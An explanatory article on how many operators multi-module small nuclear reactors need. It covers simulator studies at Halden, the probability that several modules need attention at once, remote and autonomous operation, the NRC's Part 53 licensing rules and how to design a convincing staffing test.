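Some large plants already have the controls for several reactors in one room, but each reactor has its own crew. China's proposed HTR-PM600 would have six gas-cooled reactor modules driving one 650-megawatt turbine, according to World Nuclear News' *China's demonstration HTR-PM reaches full power*. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how five operators shared a simulated plant with six such modules.

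| Operator | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Reactor operator 1 | Modules 1 and 2 |
| Reactor operator 2 | Modules 3 and 4 |
| Reactor operator 3 | Modules 5 and 6 |
| Conventional-island operator | The turbine, generator and other non-nuclear equipment |
| Shift supervisor | Coordinating the control room |

With a separate crew of three for each reactor, the same plant would need 18 people on shift.

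Working operators went through start-ups, shutdowns and accidents on the simulator and rated their workload after each one. The researchers used the ratings to train a language model to predict workload. They report the model's accuracy but not the ratings themselves. Xiao and colleagues' NuHF-Claw system also estimates workload. In a simulated emergency, it put mental workload at 100 out of 100 for the first reactor operator, 70 for the second and 80 for the third. Nobody measured these figures, but the pattern is plausible because operators with the same number of reactors can have different amounts of work. An operator with an accident on module 1 is still responsible for module 2 unless a colleague takes it over and everyone knows about the change.

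### When two reactors need attention at once

Suppose each reactor needs an operator's attention 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. With six reactors, the chance that none needs attention at a given moment is 0.95⁶, or 0.735. The chance that exactly one does is 6 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵, or 0.232. The chance that two or more do is what remains:

1 − 0.735 − 0.232 ≈ 0.033, or about 3 percent.

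For twelve reactors, the same calculation gives

1 − 0.95¹² − 12 × 0.05 × 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.118, or about 12 percent.

| Reactors | None needs attention | Exactly one | Two or more | Time with two or more, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.5% | 23.2% | 3.3% | 47 minutes |
| 12 | 54.0% | 34.1% | 11.8% | 2 hours 50 minutes |

Doubling the number of reactors more than triples the overlap, because there are 15 possible pairs among six reactors and 66 among twelve.

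A crew can handle some of this overlap easily. If modules 1 and 4 need attention together, two operators can deal with them. In the six-module control room, at least one operator would have both of their modules needing attention at once only about 0.7 percent of the time, or 11 minutes a day.

But the calculation assumes the reactors are independent, so it underestimates how much of the time they will all need attention together. If they were independent, all six would need it at once for about half a second a year. Losing the connection to the electrical grid affects all of them at once, and a two-hour loss every ten years would average 12 minutes a year, roughly 1,500 times as long. Grid failures would hardly change the 3 percent figure, but they are when the crew would be most likely to have too few people. A turbine trip could also disturb all six modules of an HTR-PM600, and a change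 in electricity demand might require several reactors to change power together.

Planned work adds to the overlap. Some specialists whom Blackett and colleagues interviewed expected that a plant with many modules would always have one preparing for, in or returning from an outage. If that module always needed attention, the chance that at least one other module also needed it would be 23 percent with six modules and 43 percent with twelve. However, a plant can bring in extra staff more easily for an outage than for a sudden fault.

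How many reactors one person can supervise is still in dispute. Blackett and colleagues cite an estimate of three to five in undisturbed running, one or two during refuelling, start-up or shutdown, and only one during an accident. The American developer NuScale says that three operators can safely run 12 modules, even when workload is high, which means four each in steady running. If an accident on one module took up one operator, the other two would have 11 modules between them, one more than the estimate allows. NuScale could answer that its design needs no operator action for 72 hours after any accident it was designed to withstand, so an accident need not occupy an operator completely.

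### Six reactors in the Halden simulator

In *Staffing in Small Modular Reactors*, Arigi and Eitrheim (2024) tested crews on this kind of work at Halden. Twenty licensed operators from American and Swedish plants, in four crews of two and four crews of three, ran six simulated small water-cooled reactors. The researchers let the crews organize the work as they liked.

The two-person crews mostly gave each operator three reactors. In the three-person crews, each operator took two neighbouring reactors, and one person often watched all six while the others worked. At first, most crews had a second person check each control action. As the scenarios became harder, the two-person crews no longer checked every action. The three-person crews mostly kept up the checks, sometimes by postponing other tasks.

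In one scenario, a reactor's power began to rise abnormally. Every three-person crew noticed within seconds on the large overview display, but the two-person crews missed it for at least a few minutes. Crews of both sizes tended to talk less when several reactors needed work, and some operators wrongly assumed they knew who was doing what.

Workload ratings did not differ systematically between the two crew sizes. The smaller crews may have kept their workload tolerable by checking and monitoring less. If so, a workload questionnaire would have made them look as well staffed as the larger crews.

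The comparison has weaknesses besides the small number of crews. The first two crews, which apparently had two operators each, trained in a classroom from pictures of the displays, while later crews practised on the simulator. The training may explain part of the difference in detection. Nobody had run several reactors before. The scenarios lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so the study could not show how crews would cope with long quiet periods.

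Earlier experiments that Arigi and Eitrheim summarize are more encouraging about small crews. In a study published in 2000, researchers compared crews at Finland's conventional Loviisa plant with crews at a simulated version that had passive safety features. Four people did better than three at the conventional plant, but two did better than four at the simulated one. One of the demanding scenarios, according to the NRC, combined a steam generator tube rupture and a stuck valve with an earlier fire in the turbine hall. The researchers thought the simulated control room suited a smaller crew. Workload was higher in the two-person crews, though, especially for the person who served as both supervisor and operator.

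That is good evidence that a simpler plant can need fewer people, but each crew had only one reactor. In a 2010 experiment, three-person crews performed tasks better when controlling one nuclear process than two. Their situation awareness was better with two, perhaps because they gave up some task performance to keep an overview.

### Control from outside the site

Every control room is some distance from its reactor, so "remote" needs a definition. *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation*, by Hughes Green, Morrow and other staff from the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory, defines remote operation as commanding and controlling a reactor from outside the site boundary. Watching a reactor's data from outside the boundary without controlling it is remote monitoring.

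| Arrangement | Who controls the reactor | Remote operation? |
|---|---|---|
| Control room on site | The crew on site | No |
| Control room on site, monitoring centre elsewhere | The crew on site, perhaps with outside advice | No |
| Control centre elsewhere, full control room on site | Normally the distant crew; people on site can take over | Yes |
| Control centre elsewhere, no full control room on site | The distant crew, with perhaps a few emergency controls on site | Yes |

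Monitoring a reactor from a distance can be hard to separate from controlling it. If a supervisor at a monitoring centre tells an operator on site to raise power, the supervisor is making the decision even though the operator works the controls.

The team drew on a 2024 workshop with the nuclear industry and on experience in other industries. The NRC has since published two longer studies, one on remote operation in April 2026 and one on autonomous operation in May, according to its *Research Information Letters* (2026). Morrow and Hughes Green explain that the first covers central control centres and arrangements that split work between people on and off site. The second defines autonomous operation and examines what new guidance reviewers need.

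One danger these researchers identify is a wrong-unit action, such as lowering the power of reactor 4 instead of reactor 3. Blackett and colleagues cite advice to make the displays for different reactors look different. But Hughes Green and colleagues warn that even small differences in colours or terms between a remote centre and a local control room could mislead people during a handover. A sensible design would probably use the same layout and terms everywhere and clearly mark which reactor each display belongs to.

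A distant crew also cannot hear a pump or feel it vibrate. Cameras and extra sensors can replace some of these cues, but only where designers thought to install them. Their signals and the operator's commands both depend on the communication link, so if it fails, the crew may lose its view of the reactor and its ability to act at the same moment. Backup links help, unless a storm that cuts the grid connection also cuts them. When Hughes Green and colleagues wrote, NRC staff were still considering whether to let safety analyses count on remote actions.

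Authority can be unclear as well. If on-site and remote operators can both control a reactor, each may wait for the other to act, or they may give conflicting commands. Operators need a reliable way to hand over control and confirm who has it. Hughes Green and colleagues describe ships that were typically piloted remotely in open water, while skilled crews on board did most of the work near the shore. A reactor owner could likewise bring staff to the site for start-ups, but those staff might arrive too late to help with a sudden fault.

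There is little nuclear experience to test any of this against. Experience from ships, offshore platforms and air traffic control can show how communication links fail and handovers go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often a remote reactor crew would make a particular mistake.

### Reactors that stay safe without an operator

Remote operation changes where the operator works, while autonomous operation aims to make the operator's actions unnecessary. Designers can achieve this with automation, passive and inherent safety, or a combination. Morrow and Hughes Green distinguish two versions that make very different demands on operators. In one, operators can do little more than shut the reactor down. In the other, they may still have to step in when something unexpected happens, so they need to understand a highly autonomous system that they have almost never controlled.

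In a 2026 study, Blackett and colleagues examined what such designs leave for people to do. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority commissioned the study to help analysts estimate the likelihood of human error at small modular reactors. Blackett's team reviewed published work and licensing documents from Britain, the United States and Canada, and interviewed 21 specialists in seven countries in early 2025.

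They argue that claims such as NuScale's 72 hours without operator action are easy to misread. The claim means that the safety analysis does not rely on operators to act in that time. Operators would probably still check that the safety systems had started and, in some designs, that the cooling pools had enough water. They might also have to act if a system failed or an accident exceeded what the designers had planned for.

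Mistakes made before an accident could matter more in these plants. If a technician isolates a passive cooling system for a test and forgets to reconnect it, operators at a conventional plant might compensate by starting other equipment. Operators at a plant with fewer people and fewer manual controls have less chance to do so. Some developers would also share maintenance staff across a fleet of plants, and some interviewees doubted that visiting workers would know a plant well enough to notice what was wrong.

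Operators might also act when they should not. Some passive systems work only once before they must be replaced or reset, which would keep the reactor offline longer. An operator could therefore be tempted to deal with the fault by hand before the passive system starts. Some interviewees thought this might be desirable if the action was easy, while others thought the safest response might be to do nothing.

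The study's main obstacle was missing data. Developers had often not decided how operators would work, or had removed the details from public documents. Few simulators of these reactors existed, and outsiders could rarely use them. Data were especially scarce on field and maintenance staff, whose mistakes the researchers expect to become more important. Most existing methods for estimating human error come from largely analog control rooms. The interviews cannot fill these gaps because they recorded specialists' expectations, and the specialists disagreed even about whether operators would have too little to do.

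### What Part 53 requires

Older American rules base the minimum number of licensed operators on how many reactors a plant has. In March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, a new set of licensing rules that developers can choose to use, as Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* explains. Part 53 divides plants by whether they need operators to limit the effects of an accident.

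| | Interaction-dependent plant | Self-reliant plant |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the effects of an accident | May need operators to act | Does not depend on operators |
| Operator licences | Each operator holds an individual licence | A general licence covers qualified staff |
| Staffing | Must keep to an approved staffing plan | Must keep to an approved staffing plan |

eCFR's *§ 53.810 Generally licensed reactor operators* grants the general licence by rule, so operators do not each apply for one. The licence stops covering people when they leave jobs that may involve the reactor's controls. The plant's owner is responsible for training and examining these operators and for keeping them proficient.

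A self-reliant plant may still have a crew. Under eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements*, both kinds of plant must maintain the staffing in their approved plan until they have shut down permanently and removed the fuel. The label also doesn't indicate how much routine work there is, so a self-reliant plant with twelve reactors could still keep its crew very busy.

The NRC also adjusts how closely it examines each application. Its usual guidance for human factors reviews was written for large water-cooled reactors and could demand too much of a simple plant while missing what is new about it. NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) gives reviewers five steps:

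1. Describe the plant, how people will run it, and which human actions matter to safety.
2. Pick the features most likely to affect safety or make people's work difficult.
3. Decide which parts of the applicant's human factors work to examine for each feature.
4. Choose the standards and guidance to judge them by.
5. Combine these choices into a review plan.

A reviewer assessing a six-reactor control room might concentrate on actions taken on the wrong unit and examine the displays, staffing and simulator tests closely. With a self-reliant microreactor, the reviewer might spend more time on how people monitor it and shut it down.

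Hughes Green and colleagues expect a narrower review when safety doesn't depend on any important human action. This saves effort, but it could miss errors such as a technician leaving a cooling system disconnected. Part 53 covers that risk in principle, because its human factors requirement extends to work that keeps safety functions available, and the NRC's guidance lets reviewers choose to examine maintenance and testing. How well this works will depend on whether reviewers examine that work at plants that appear to need no operators.

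### What a staffing test has to show

Smaller crews are easiest to justify when the plant needs less work from people. If six reactors really need attention only 5 percent of the time, six full crews would spend most of their shifts waiting, and underload has its own risks. Small reactors may also be too expensive to build if each needs as many staff as a large one. Some developers consider remote operation essential to their business, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proposed Classifications of Remote Operations for Nuclear Reactors*.

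A crew that is large enough on average may be too small when several reactors are in trouble. Extra staff cannot always arrive in time, and those who do still need time to learn what is happening. Evidence from the Halden crews also suggests that checking and monitoring may suffer first, which can make a small crew look efficient until it misses something.

A convincing test would therefore use the smallest crew the owner wants to employ and present it with an event that affects all the reactors, such as loss of the grid, while one is already in an outage. For a remote plant, the link should fail during a handover. Testers should record wrong-unit actions, skipped checks, and how long the crew takes to notice each fault. They should also run the same events with a larger crew, or they will not know what an extra person would have caught. As in any test of a new control room, they should measure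 each person's workload, including the supervisor's, and include some long quiet periods.

A few passes on such a test would be weak evidence that crews rarely fail. If eight crews all succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31 percent, because at that rate eight crews in a row would succeed about one time in 20 (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). By the same standard, showing that no more than 5 percent of crews would fail takes 59 successes in a row, and few plants have that many crews. Testers can learn more from a small number of crews by measuring how much time each had left, since pass/fail results don't distinguish a crew that acts with ten seconds to spare from one that acts with ten minutes to spare.
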